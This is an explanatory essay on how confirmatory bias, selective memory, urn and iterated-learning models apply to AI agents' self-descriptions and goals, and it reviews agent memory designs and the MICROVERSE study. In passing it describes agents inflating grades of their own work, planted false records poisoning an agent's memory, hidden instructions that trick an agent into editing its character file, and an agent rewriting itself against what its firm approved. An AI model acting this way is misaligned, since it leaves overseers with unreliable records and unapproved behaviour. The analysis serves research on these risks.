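Psychologists don't know how strongly people forget information that contradicts their self-views, but simple models can show what would follow from different degrees of bias. In one model of confirmatory bias, a false belief can become permanent. In the Pólya urn model, early accidents can have lasting effects even without bias. In models of iterated learning, a learner who repeatedly learns from their own output returns to what they were initially inclined to believe. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrations, not estimates for any real person or AI agent.

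### Misreading contrary evidence

In *First Impressions Matter*, Rabin and Schrag (1999) modelled a person deciding which of two hypotheses is true. She starts with no preference and receives a series of signals, each of which has a probability *t*, greater than one half, of pointing to the truth. She favours the hypothesis that seems to have more signals supporting it so far. When a signal contradicts that hypothesis, she misreads it as support with probability *q*. She always reads supporting signals correctly and doesn't know that she misreads any.

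Suppose a woman is likeable, and 70% of people's reactions to her are friendly, but she has come to think that she is dislikable. A reaction will seem to support her belief if it really is unfriendly, or if it is friendly and she misreads it. The probability of apparent support is therefore

(1 − *t*) + *tq*.

Her false belief tends to grow stronger if this exceeds one half, which happens when *q* is greater than 1 − 1/(2*t*). When *t* is 0.7, the threshold is about 0.29. If she then misreads 40% of friendly reactions, 58% of all reactions will seem unfriendly to her.

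She could still change her mind after a run of reactions too friendly to misread. If each signal appears to support her belief with probability *y* above one half, and supporting signals outnumber opposing ones by *m*, the chance that this lead ever disappears is ((1 − *y*)/*y*)^*m*. When *y* is 0.58, the chance is about one in five for a lead of five signals and about one in twenty-five for a lead of ten. When *y* is one half or less, any lead is certain to disappear eventually.

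If she never misread evidence, enough of it would always lead her to the truth. With *t* at 0.7 and *q* at 0.4, she would end up certain of the false hypothesis about 13% of the time, even with no initial opinion and unlimited evidence.

The threshold also depends on how informative the signals are. If 90% of signals are right, a false belief can become permanent only if she misreads 44% of the contrary ones, but if only 55% are right, 9% is enough. In one of Rabin and Schrag's examples, a person who starts 60% confident of something false, receives signals that are right 55% of the time and misreads a third of the contrary ones has a nearly 80% chance of never giving up the belief. A mild bias could therefore do most harm where feedback is vague, as polite feedback often is.

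Rabin and Schrag expect much the same results if people overlook contrary evidence instead of misreading it, but it takes a stronger bias to produce them. A friendly reaction that the woman misreads counts in favour of her false belief, while one she forgets doesn't count at all. If she only forgets, the threshold is exactly twice as high, or 0.57 when *t* is 0.7. This higher threshold also applies if she notices a compliment but disbelieves it. The lower one applies only if she treats the compliment as evidence that she is dislikable, perhaps by deciding that the man who gave it was mocking her.

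Some evidence suggests that people do misread information in this way. In a 1983 experiment by Darley and Gross, which Rabin and Schrag describe, 70 undergraduates estimated the reading level of a nine-year-old girl. Those who thought she came from a well-off family put it about 0.4 of a school grade higher than those who thought she came from a poor one. Among students who also watched her answer questions, some correctly and some not, the gap was almost a full grade, although both groups had seen the same answers. But the students were judging a stranger, so the experiment doesn't show how often people misread evidence about themselves.

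Clear evidence limits the damage. Suppose the woman cannot misread a share *u* of the signals, perhaps because they are as plain as an exam mark. Her overall rate of misreading is then *q*(1 − *u*). If *q* is 0.4, the rate falls below the threshold once *u* exceeds about 29%, and any lead for the false belief is then certain to disappear eventually. If she misreads every contrary signal she can, *u* must exceed 71%. This assumes that the clear signals are as accurate as the others and that she gives them equal weight.

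For the purchasing agent described earlier, a delivery date would be harder to misread than its own note that a supplier "did its best". But a second opinion on such notes may not be enough. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that grade their own past work and store the grades. It proved that a checking signal can correct inflated grades only if its errors are sufficiently independent of the agent's own. In the paper's experiments, a more capable model that regraded the work did not meet this condition, because its mistakes still tended to follow the agent's.

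### A fixed bias in recall

In Rabin and Schrag's model, the bias always favours the current belief. If the woman became convinced that she was likeable, she would start to misread insults as friendly. A memory bias might instead favour the same kind of experience whatever the person currently believes. In *Selective-Memory Equilibrium*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024) worked out the long-run effects of such a bias.

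Fudenberg and his colleagues model people who remember some experiences more often than others and treat the ones they remember as if nothing else had happened. In a *selective-memory equilibrium*, people choose the best action given their beliefs, and those beliefs are the ones that best fit what they remember of the experiences that action tends to produce. The researchers proved that if a person's behaviour settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium.

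In one of their examples, a man passes half the IQ tests he takes. He remembers every pass but only 80% of his failures. In the long run he thinks his chance of passing is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 5/9,

or about 56%. The example relates to an experiment in which people were about 20% more likely to say they could not recall their IQ results a month later if the results had been bad.

The same calculation works for someone with a negative self-view. If 70% of reactions to a woman are friendly, and she remembers all the unfriendly ones but only 30% of the friendly ones, she will think that 41% are friendly. But her estimate isn't locked in. If 90% of reactions became friendly, it would rise to 73%. That is still too low, but she would reach the same estimate whatever she had believed at first.

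People's choices can make a fixed bias more harmful. Suppose the man with the flattering memory also works on projects with a colleague. He overestimates his own ability by about 6 percentage points, so the projects fail more often than he expects, and he blames the colleague. If they share the work equally, he underestimates the colleague by about 6 points. If he responds by taking on 80% of the work, the colleague would have to be much worse to explain the same disappointing results, so the underestimate grows to 22 points and gives him even more reason not to delegate.

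Imperfect recall can also lead people to correct a mistake. Suppose the purchasing agent is optimistic about a new supplier, which is in fact better than the old one, but the first few deliveries are late. An agent that consults the same records every time may never order from the new supplier again, and so never learn that the supplier is better. An agent that recalls a random selection of records each time will eventually recall none of the late deliveries, return to its original optimism and place another order. Fudenberg and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that selective memory can cause less lasting inefficiency than giving all past evidence too little weight.

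These results describe people who don't know that their memory is selective. The voter in *Memory Manipulation* (2026), by contrast, takes into account that he may have failed to recall some of what he learned about immigration. A woman who knew that she remembered only half the compliments she received could likewise correct for this by counting each remembered compliment twice. Few people could estimate what fraction they remember, but an agent's developers may be able to work it out from the rules that determine which records the software retrieves.

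Memory may also be too limited for beliefs to settle. *Learning, Limited Memory, and Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2024) models people who recall only a limited number of experiences, however many they have had, so their beliefs keep changing. If 30% of an agent's notes favour reliability and it retrieves five at random, most of the five will favour reliability in about one session out of six. If recalling a note makes the agent more likely to recall it next time, its beliefs will come in streaks. The agent could then favour reliability in its purchases for a week after a correction without the correction being the cause.

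### Copying memories without any bias

The Pólya urn is a model of reinforcement from the 1920s. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, the share of red balls always settles on some value, but that value is random. With this starting mix, every value between 0% and 100% is equally likely.

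Nothing in the urn favours either colour. If 60% of the balls are red, there is a 60% chance that the next ball added will be red, so on average the share stays the same. But chance moves the share less as balls are added. The first draw leaves two balls of one colour and one of the other, which raises the expected final share of the colour drawn from a half to two-thirds. In an urn that starts with 500 balls of each colour, the final share of red will nearly always be between 47% and 53%. Outcomes that depend on early events in this way are called *path dependent*.

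An agent would behave like the urn if it drew a note from its memory at random, acted on it and stored another note of the same kind. Suppose it has ten notes, one favouring reliability and nine favouring low prices. The firm adds ten notes favouring reliability, and their share rises from 10% to 55% (11 out of 20). If the firm had waited until the agent had 1,000 notes, 100 of them favouring reliability, the same ten additions would have raised the share only to 11% (110 out of 1,010). The correction becomes less effective as the memory grows, even though the agent accepts every new note and remembers all of them equally well.

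Most of the agent's notes derive from the first few. If it began with ten real observations and copied them until it had 1,000 notes, it still has only ten observations' worth of evidence. But its goal would be as hard to correct as if all 1,000 notes were independent observations, in which case ten more should not change it much.

The urn is also a borderline case. If the chance of drawing each of two colours were proportional to the square of its share, a colour with 60% of the balls would have a 69% chance of being drawn next, and its lead would tend to grow. If the chance were proportional to the square root, that colour would have a 55% chance, and its lead would tend to shrink. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes a similar contrast in a model of online recommendations, where weaker reinforcement evens out the clicks between two items and stronger reinforcement eventually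 concentrates them all on one.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, treated a language-model agent's memory as an urn of this more general kind. The agent answered questions using records drawn at random from a store, then added its answers to the store without deleting anything. The researchers planted false records and measured how the agent's rate of copying falsehoods varied with the number of false records it retrieved.

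The critical copying rate in their main setting was 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of records the agent retrieves at a time. While a falsehood is still rare, an agent that retrieves five records comes across it about five times as often as its share of the store would suggest, so the falsehood spreads if the agent copies it more than one in every five times it retrieves it. In 353 of 360 runs with real facts, comparing the measured copying rate with this threshold correctly predicted whether the share of false records would rise or fall.

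Most runs ended with the store either largely false or largely free of falsehoods. Only 3.6% of 220 runs ended in the middle range, compared with the 20.6% expected if results were spread evenly. Chen and colleagues then replaced the model with a simulated reader whose copying did not depend on what it retrieved, and 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle. The split therefore came from the model's tendency to copy a falsehood more often when it retrieved more false records. They also found that a fixed amount of verified information helped more early than late, as expected from the urn model.

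The study covered facts, such as the names of capital cities, and an agent may copy statements about its own goals at a different rate. The figures also depend on drawing records at random. When the researchers instead ranked records by similarity to the question, the share of runs in which falsehoods took over changed by 50 percentage points.

### Relearning from one's own output

Linguists developed iterated learning to explain how languages change as each generation learns from the last. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) models a chain of learners. Each learner hears some sentences, infers which language they came from and produces new sentences for the next learner, who learns only from those sentences. Learners start with a *prior*, the probability they give to each possible language before hearing anything. They use Bayes' rule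 to update these probabilities based on what they hear, then choose a language at random in proportion to its updated probability.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that after enough generations, the probability that a learner speaks a given language equals its prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke. The sentences that started the chain influence the next few learners and then fade, while the prior affects every learner in turn. Once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. If learners speak each language *h* with its prior probability *P*(*h*), the sentences *d* they produce are as varied as the next learner would expect, and averaging the updated beliefs over those sentences gives back the prior:

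Σ *P*(*h* | *d*) *P*(*d*) = *P*(*h*).

A reflecting agent could form such a chain by itself. Suppose that at each reflection the purchasing agent reads its recent notes, infers what kind of buyer it is, writes a new self-description and discards the old one along with the notes. Its underlying model gives a 20% prior probability to being a frugal buyer and 80% to being one who values reliability. If the agent starts out frugal, the probability that it still describes itself as frugal after *n* reflections is

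0.2 + 0.8*λ*^*n*,

where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the notes preserve the old description. With *λ* at 0.9, the probability is 48% after ten reflections, 30% after twenty and almost exactly 20% after fifty. Reading more notes at each reflection would preserve the description better, but it would only delay the result. With *λ* at 0.99, the probability is still 68% after fifty reflections, and it too ends at 20%.

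The model therefore predicts a statistical return to the model default. If a firm ran a hundred such agents, about twenty would describe themselves as frugal at any given time, and individual agents would sometimes switch. Someone who looked at one of the twenty might wrongly conclude that its original goal had become entrenched.

The result changes if learners always choose the most probable language instead of choosing at random. In one of Griffiths and Kalish's examples, two languages call for the same response in some situations. Learners can't use these responses to tell the languages apart, so they always pick the one with the higher prior probability. If the languages agree half the time and speakers make errors 5% of the time, that language ends up with a 95% share, whether its prior probability was 60% or 90%. An agent that always wrote down its most probable self-description could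 similarly turn a slight default preference into a nearly universal one.

It isn't clear which rule fits language models better. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) relies on the convergence result to measure what models assume, repeatedly giving a model data based on its own previous answer. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) re-examines one of those tasks to distinguish random choices from deterministic ones, since the method works as intended only if the model's choices are random in the right way. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Ren and colleagues proved in 2024 that the classical result holds for language models if they learn from input text approximately as Bayes' rule requires.

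The result is also hard to apply to agents because the prior that matters is the model's tendency when it is asked to write a self-description, which may differ from its tendency when it acts. A model might usually write that it values balance and transparency, yet buy whatever is cheapest when it has no self-description. Its self-descriptions and its purchases could then drift towards different defaults.

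The chain can also stay at the first learner's language forever, if the two languages never agree and nobody makes errors, because every learner then recovers the previous learner's language perfectly. Software that copies a self-description word for word would preserve it in the same way. An edited version would persist just as well, so the description would not be entrenched in the sense of resisting correction.

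### The assumption that separates the outcomes

All these models can be compared by how the next piece of remembered evidence depends on the evidence already in memory. Let *x* be the share of an agent's notes that support its current goal, and *g*(*x*) the probability that the next note will support it. The share tends to rise when *g*(*x*) is greater than *x* and to fall when *g*(*x*) is less than *x*.

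| How the next note depends on existing ones | Long-run result | Effect of adding contrary notes |
|---|---|---|
| *g*(*x*) is above *x* when *x* is high and below it when *x* is low | Lock-in at one extreme or the other | Fades unless it pushes *x* past the tipping point |
| *g*(*x*) equals *x* | Path dependence | Lasts, but is smaller in a larger store |
| *g*(*x*) is always closer than *x* to a fixed value | Drift to that value | Fades, whichever way it pushed |

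Rabin and Schrag's model belongs in the first row, although it tracks a belief rather than a store of notes. With *t* at 0.7 and *q* at 0.4, reactions seem friendly to the woman 82% of the time while she thinks she is likeable, but only 42% of the time while she thinks she isn't, so she sees enough apparent support to sustain whichever belief she holds. With a fixed bias in recall, the share of friendly reactions among those she remembers is the same whatever she believes, so her estimate can settle at only one value.

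Lock-in therefore requires a memory bias that depends on the current belief and is strong enough to outweigh the contrary evidence that gets through. The experiments on human recall do not show that either condition holds for people with negative self-views. For an agent, both conditions could hold if the software used the self-description to decide which notes to retrieve and the agent's new notes closely followed the retrieved ones.

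How far an agent drifts from its starting point depends partly on whether it replaces its old notes or adds to them. Suppose that 80% of its notes favour low prices, compared with 20% under the model's default, a gap of 60 points. Each new note copies an old one 95% of the time and follows the default otherwise. If the agent keeps all its notes, the expected gap shrinks only to about 48 points as the number of notes grows from ten to 1,000. If it instead keeps a single self-description and replaces it by the same rule, the expected gap is below one point after ninety rewrites. An agent that keeps every note but regularly rewrites its self-description could therefore lose a goal from the description long before losing it from the notes.

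## How an agent's self-description shapes its actions and its memory

Whether an agent's goal becomes fixed or drifts depends partly on how its software records events and which records it later returns to the model. Suppose an agent maintains a firm's online shop, including installing software updates, and its self-description includes the line "I value speed over caution." Real self-descriptions can be blunter, and *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) reproduces one that includes "Bold > Safe. Now > Later."

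One evening the agent installs an update without testing it, and the shop goes down for two hours. To learn from this, the agent must retain information about the failure through every step between the outage and the next update.

### Designs from 2023 and today

*Generative Agents* (2023) describes a small simulated town, Smallville, whose 25 characters were run by a model that powered ChatGPT at the time. The researchers wrote a paragraph about each character and split it into memories. The software then added a running log of what the character saw and did.

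*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) borrows an idea from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small working memory and its larger disk. The model's input includes a short block of text with the agent's persona and key facts. The agent can rewrite this block, and it decides what to save to outside storage and what to look up there.

Some current systems keep an agent's self-description and memory in ordinary text files. OpenClaw, which Peter Steinberger launched in November 2025, uses SOUL.md for the agent's character and MEMORY.md for its long-term memory. *Autoreflection* (2026) notes that theories of the self usually treat identity and memory as internal, but here they are files people can inspect and edit. The older designs still matter because, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most systems that retrieve stored memories still use the selection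 method from *Generative Agents*.

### From the file to the action

The cycle begins when the software puts the self-description into the model's input. OpenClaw's *System prompt* says this happens on every turn, so the agent doesn't have to look it up. In Hermes, a competing system, SOUL.md comes first in the input. Nous Research's *Use SOUL.md with Hermes* recommends using the file to set, among other things, how the agent handles uncertainty. The shop agent would therefore read that it values speed before reading anything about the update.

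An agent's self-description can change its decisions. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave a model five ambiguous tasks, such as deciding whether to roll out a security patch on incomplete information. Replacing a careful self-description with a decisive one raised the model's average score for favouring immediate action from 3.0 to 6.0, before the model had any memories to draw on. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were few tasks and another model assigned the scores.

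Like the purchasing agent that ordered only from cheap suppliers, the shop agent limits its own evidence. If it never tests updates, it will have no record of a test that caught a fault.

### Recording the outage

In *Generative Agents*, the software stores plain statements such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries". A record that the shop was offline from seven until nine would be hard to slant favourably.

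MemGPT and OpenClaw let the agent decide more of what it remembers. When a conversation is about to exceed the model's input limit, MemGPT prompts the agent to save what matters, then replaces some of the messages with a summary. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes a similar reminder. The agent can see its self-description when it chooses what to save, and it might write, "Shop went down, but I had it back up fast."

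That note could do more harm than no note, just as, in Rabin and Schrag's model, misreading contrary evidence does more harm than overlooking it.

Repeated summarising could also magnify a small bias, because MemGPT bases each new summary partly on the last one. If each new summary kept 90% of the details about successes and 70% of those about failures, 59% of the success details and 17% of the failure details would remain after five summaries.

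However, the original messages stay in storage, where the agent can search them. In one of Packer and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 35% of questions about earlier conversations when it had only a summary, and 93% when it could search the full record. The full record would help the shop agent only if it searched for outages.

### Scoring its importance

The software in *Generative Agents* prompts the model to rate each memory's "poignancy" from 1 (such as brushing one's teeth) to 10 (such as a break-up). The prompt includes the memory but not the character's self-description, so a character's view of itself can affect the score only through the wording of the memory. A two-hour outage would probably score highly, so this step could make failures easier to recall than successes, whatever the agent's self-description.

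OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes a process that runs every night by default and moves some recent notes into MEMORY.md. The process scores each note, and almost half of the basic score depends on how often the note has come up, on how many days, and in response to how many different searches. A note must also have been recalled a minimum number of times to qualify.

A lesson such as "quick fixes work", which the agent looks up in many sessions, could easily pass, while a single outage that it never looks up again would not. But that day's notes would still record the outage, and the agent can also write important facts into MEMORY.md as it works.

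OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a system that condenses memories for hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. Those memories are mostly about the user's preferences and projects, so they are less likely to entrench the assistant's view of itself.

### Retrieving it before the next update

When the next update arrives, software like that in *Generative Agents* would score each memory by adding three numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

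score = recency + importance + relevance.

Recency falls by 0.5% for every simulated hour since the software last retrieved the memory. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. Two of the shop agent's memories might score as follows.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed an update at once and the manager was pleased | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
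| Skipped the tests and the shop went down for two hours | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

The outage ranks first. But suppose the agent searches for "how to install this update quickly", and relevance changes to 0.9 for the success and 0.6 for the outage. The totals become 2.1 and 1.9, so the success now ranks first. Agents in MemGPT and OpenClaw write their own searches, so an agent's choice of words could favour memories that confirm its self-description, much as Swann and Read's participants chose questions likely to confirm their self-views.

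Retrieving a memory also resets its recency. After a week without use, a memory's recency before scaling falls to 43% of its starting value, so memories the agent uses often have an advantage over those it rarely uses. This matters less when the model's input has room for many memories, because the memory of the outage then only has to rank high enough to be included.

*From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), reports that agents tend to repeat a course of action when they retrieve a memory of it working. This can cause errors when the circumstances are slightly different.

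### Reflecting and rewriting

In *Generative Agents*, a character reflects when the total importance score of recent events exceeds 150, which happened two or three times a day. The model reads the 100 latest records and suggests three questions that those records could answer. It then retrieves memories relevant to each question and draws conclusions from them, for example that a student called Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research.

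The software stores these conclusions as new memories, and later reflections can build on them. If the shop agent retrieved both "I get results by acting fast" and the successes that led to this conclusion, it could count the same evidence twice.

The software also regularly rebuilds a summary of each character, including their main motivations. It retrieves memories about the character's "core characteristics", has the model summarise them, and adds the character's name, age and listed traits. Enough outages could remove "fast" from the summary if it came from the memories, but not if it were a listed trait.

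OpenClaw's nightly process updates MEMORY.md but not SOUL.md, the character file, which changes only if the agent or a person edits it. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* encourages the agent to edit the file with the line "As you learn who you are, update it," and includes a request to tell the user about any change. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a system whose similar file ends with an instruction not to modify it.

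OpenClaw's developers have added safeguards that affect how confirming notes build up. Before the nightly process learns from a conversation, it removes from that conversation any notes the software had supplied from memory, so the agent can't learn a note again just because it retrieved it. This blocks the simplest form of copying in the Pólya urn model. But if an old note leads the agent to skip another test, the agent can still record that as a new event.

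The process also rejects any rewrite that would remove more than a quarter of the existing entries. This could slow both drift and correction, but not by much, since five consecutive rewrites could still remove about three-quarters of the original entries.

### Entrenchment without a motive

This cycle can occur even if the agent has no desire to confirm its self-description. Training teaches a language model to continue text plausibly, so an agent described as valuing speed over caution is likely to decide quickly. It truthfully records each quick decision. When it next reflects, it finds a long list of them and concludes that it is a fast worker.

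The self-description helped to produce the evidence for that conclusion, reasonable as it seems. Suppose that with the file present, the agent would act quickly 90% of the time whether it is naturally hasty or would be careful without the file. Each quick decision then multiplies the odds that it is naturally hasty by 0.9/0.9, or 1, so even a hundred such decisions should leave it no surer. Psychologists would recognise the agent's inference from its own behaviour as self-perception, here made without allowing for why it acted as it did.

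Tallam describes a similar sequence: a change to an agent's self-description alters what it notices and therefore what it stores. Tallam is more concerned about agents that also train on their own output, which could become more coherent while responding less to outside correction. The shop agent's parameters stay fixed, so this feedback occurs only through its files.

This argument explains why the agent's preference for speed would last and gain support. To be entrenched, the preference would also have to survive the outage and an instruction to slow down, which it might if the file described someone who ignores warnings. The bold persona in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* has a set response to warnings: "Life's too short to play it safe!" A model playing that character could dismiss the outage even if it had no motive to protect itself.

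By the same reasoning, an agent whose file described it as quick to admit mistakes would stay in character by slowing down after the outage. Some self-descriptions should therefore entrench an agent's goals, while others should make the agent easy to correct. Researchers could test this by giving agents files that differ only in the sentence about warnings.

### Why the agent might change anyway

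A language model may have nothing like people's fear of not knowing themselves. If so, it lacks one of the reasons people argue with compliments or seek out critics, so the comparison with people is probably weakest when someone contradicts the agent outright.

Developers also train models to follow instructions. In *Generative Agents*, a user could command a character by speaking as its "inner voice". When a user told John Lin, who runs a pharmacy, that he was going to stand in the local election, John decided to stand and told his wife and son.

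One sentence had given him a new goal, but this is weak evidence against entrenchment because the goal didn't conflict with his old ones. His original description even said he liked to discuss local politics.

Obedience can also help preserve an old goal, because the self-description may work as an instruction. *AUGUSTUS* (2025) reproduces a prompt in which the developers tell the agent that its persona text guides how it behaves and responds. If the firm asked the shop agent to slow down, the model would have two conflicting instructions, and its choice would depend on which one it was trained to put first. The firm's request would also be gone by the next session unless someone stored it.

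The underlying model also has a character of its own. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (Yoshizawa and Kanai, 2026) summarises a proposal by Anthropic researchers that models first learn to represent many characters, and that further training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is right, the role of hasty shop agent competes with the Assistant, the model's established default.

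Tallam thinks training currently often outweighs simple edits to a self-description, particularly when the edits conflict with safety training. The effect also varies between models. When Tallam gave two small models a self-description that favoured directness over caveats, one model's answers became 68% shorter and the other's only 11% shorter. Length is a crude measure of character, but the difference suggests that a self-description can't determine an agent's behaviour by itself.

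In *Agent Identity Evals*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) also found that agents' self-descriptions moved away from their starting text over repeated exchanges, which is closer to drift than to lock-in.

### From self-views to goals

Even if an agent's view of itself became entrenched, its goals might not. Swann has remarked that people's important self-views are tied to their plans. A student who thinks she is good at science may plan to become a doctor, and losing that self-view could make her give up the plan. But she could also keep the self-view and decide to become an engineer instead.

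Many agents' self-descriptions already include goals, because developers write them into the agents' profiles. The summaries in *Generative Agents* include each character's motivations. In *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026), every simulated character has an explicit goal for a social event. Packer and colleagues designed MemGPT so that an agent could revise the text in its input to reflect its "evolving understanding of its current objectives and responsibilities".

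Developers often want these goals to last. Luo and colleagues explain that agents can stray from their overall objective even when each step seems sensible, and that keeping the goal in memory helps prevent this. But a goal is not entrenched if it lasts only because the software keeps supplying it.

Other designs keep character and goals further apart. OpenClaw advises users to put operating rules in AGENTS.md and to use SOUL.md for voice, stance and style. The shop agent could then keep its brisk manner indefinitely and still test every update, because a rule in AGENTS.md would require it.

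Yoshizawa and Kanai similarly treat an agent's self-model and its goals as separate components of a self. To test whether a goal is really the agent's own, they propose checking whether the agent will give something up to keep a commitment that no current instruction requires, and whether it revises the commitment when given good reasons.

The self-description "I value speed over caution" falls somewhere between a trait and a goal. It ranks two things the agent might aim for, whereas "I am fast" would describe only how the agent works. The ranking could affect the agent's choices on any task, but it doesn't determine what the agent is trying to achieve. If an agent with this self-description were told to prevent outages, it might accept the new goal and pursue it hastily.

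Even a goal that a model treats as part of itself may be easy to replace, as Hao and Ho's experiment suggests.

### A self-description as a constitution

Tallam argues that a self-description loaded into every interaction works "less like aspiration and more like constitution". A person who writes "I am decisive" in a diary may be no more decisive the next day. People usually need time and practice to change, which gives others a chance to notice and object. But when an agent edits its self-description, the new text can affect its next action.

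Tallam concludes from this that change can happen without the usual delays, and that it becomes harder to say who is responsible for what the agent does. If the firm approved a careful agent, and the agent then rewrote itself as a hasty one and caused an outage, the firm never approved the character that made the decision.

The comparison to a constitution is useful because it treats the self-description as governing behaviour, not just reporting it. But constitutions are usually hard to amend, whereas OpenClaw's template lets the agent change its own file as long as it tells the user. *Autoreflection* warns that outsiders could also trick an agent into editing the file by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. A read-only file is closer to a constitution because the agent can't edit it.

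A constitution's effect also depends on how it is interpreted and enforced. Two models may interpret the same text differently. OpenClaw describes the safety rules in its prompt as advisory and recommends separate controls, such as human approval, where a rule must hold. Restoring an agent's old self-description may not restore its old behaviour if it has accumulated memories under a different one, as Tallam found in a small experiment.

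### Talking like a stable self

An agent may describe itself in the same way for months without acting accordingly. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, distinguish between talking like a stable self and being organised like one. They start from the premise that a self-description can influence an action only if it is in some way present when the model chooses that action, so text that remains in storage has no effect.

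Suppose the shop agent's self-description has three lines: it maintains the shop, it values speed, and it never touches payment records. When asked about each line, the agent retrieves the right one and answers correctly. But when the agent installs an update, its software might retrieve only the line about speed. The agent could then damage the payment records, even though it had stated the rule against touching them a minute earlier.

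Perrier and Bennett propose two scores for this, both calculated over short stretches of an agent's activity. The weak score is the share of stretches in which every part of the self-description is present at some point. The strong score is the share in which all the parts are present together at one step. The strong score can't exceed the weak one. In the payment example, the weak score could be 100% while the strong score was zero.

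Both scores depend on the length of the stretch. Suppose each of the three parts is present at 80% of steps, independently of the others. Over stretches of five steps, the weak score would be above 99% and the strong score about 97%. Yet all three parts would be present together at only 51% of individual steps, and the same rate would apply to the steps where the agent acts. A researcher who wants to know what governs the agent's actions should therefore check which parts are present at those steps.

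Even the strong score measures only whether the text was available, not whether the model followed it. In the published abstract, Perrier and Bennett say that the parts must be present together to govern behaviour together, but that this is not sufficient.

OpenClaw loads the whole file on every turn, which removes much of the problem for the main agent. But it also lets an agent hand work to helper agents. According to OpenClaw's documentation, these helpers receive AGENTS.md and a file about tools, but not SOUL.md or MEMORY.md. If the shop agent gave the next update to a helper, the helper might test the update carefully because it had never received the line about speed. The shop agent could still describe itself as fast, and its file would not show that anything had changed.

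## Whether agents' self-descriptions and goals drift or hold

Most studies of drift have tracked how agents behave. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead tracked whether and how agents changed their self-descriptions when nobody told them to.

### Twenty-five agents in a desert

The agents all ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and lived in a simulated desert, a 50-by-50 grid with a water source at the centre. At every step, each agent lost water and could take one action, such as moving, drinking, trading, talking or attacking. An agent died when it ran out of water.

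Each agent began with a profile that set out its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The software kept one copy that nobody could alter and gave the agent another to revise. The 25 characters ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless, and one of the ruthless ones, Mire, started with no moral boundaries.

The agents wrote their own memories and, as in *Generative Agents*, reflected once the new memories' importance scores added up to a set threshold. The model was then given both profiles and some high-scoring memories, and could revise the editable profile, which it could not do at any other time. The software saved every profile at fixed intervals, so the researchers had a record even of agents that never revised anything.

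In one study, Ng and colleagues ran the simulation for 40 steps at each of three thresholds.

| Threshold | Agents that revised their profile | Average step of first revision | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 of 25 | 18.6 | 12 |
| 80 | 2 of 25 | 27.0 | 17 |
| 150 | 1 of 25 | 35.0 | 10 |

Agents with a lower threshold revised more often and sooner, which is unsurprising because they had more chances to revise. An agent that stored one memory per step, with an average importance of 5, would first reflect at step 8 under the lowest threshold and at step 30 under the highest, which is the threshold used in *Generative Agents*.

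The other study was a pilot of nine runs, each lasting up to 300 steps, in which the agents added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles. Ng and colleagues sorted these by theme and found that the largest group, with 27 boundaries, concerned self-deception. An agent called Seraveth wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Another, Hale, revised its profile five times in one run without completing a trade, and finally described itself as "capable of self-deception".

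Swann argues that people with a settled self-view look for reasons to keep it, but these agents wrote down reasons to distrust their own account of themselves. The reflection prompt did not mention self-deception, so the agents weren't copying the term from it. But it did ask them to compare their original and current profiles, and a model trained to be honest may answer with a confession regardless of what happened in the desert. The researchers also chose the themes after reading the boundaries, and nobody has independently repeated the sorting.

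### Why few revisions do not show entrenchment

Across the three thresholds, 67 of the 75 profiles did not change. Many of those agents may never have had the chance to revise theirs. The water source replaced about 37 units per step while 25 living agents lost 50, and 36 of the 75 agents died within the 40 steps. Hale died before reflecting in six of the pilot's nine runs.

The main results give the number of profile revisions but not how often an agent reflected and changed nothing, so we can't judge how firmly the agents held to their profiles. At the threshold of 40, five of the 25 agents changed their profiles. That could be every agent that reflected, or only a fifth of them if all 25 did.

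The reflection prompt could have pushed the count in either direction. Asking an agent whether it has changed suggests that it should have. But the prompt also showed the agent its original profile each time, which may have kept it close to its starting point. Learners in models of iterated learning have no such reminder of the first version.

An agent may also revise its profile without changing its behavior. The software did not enforce the boundaries, so an agent could promise not to attack anyone and then attack. Ng and colleagues recorded the agents' actions but have not yet tested whether new boundaries predict those actions.

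Some ruthless agents added boundaries that protected others, with a net gain of two at each of the lower thresholds and none at 150. This could be a return to the model default, since developers train models like Claude to be helpful and avoid harm. Testing this would require a control group of agents with no assigned character, which the researchers have not run. The result also depends on what counts as protecting others. In one pilot run, the ruthless agents gained nine boundaries overall, but only one that protected others.

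The eight revisions therefore amount to slight drift, possibly towards the default, in one model, with one run per threshold. The other 67 profiles persisted, but water shortages aren't evidence against a profile, and nobody asked the agents to give theirs up.

### Drift away from an assigned goal

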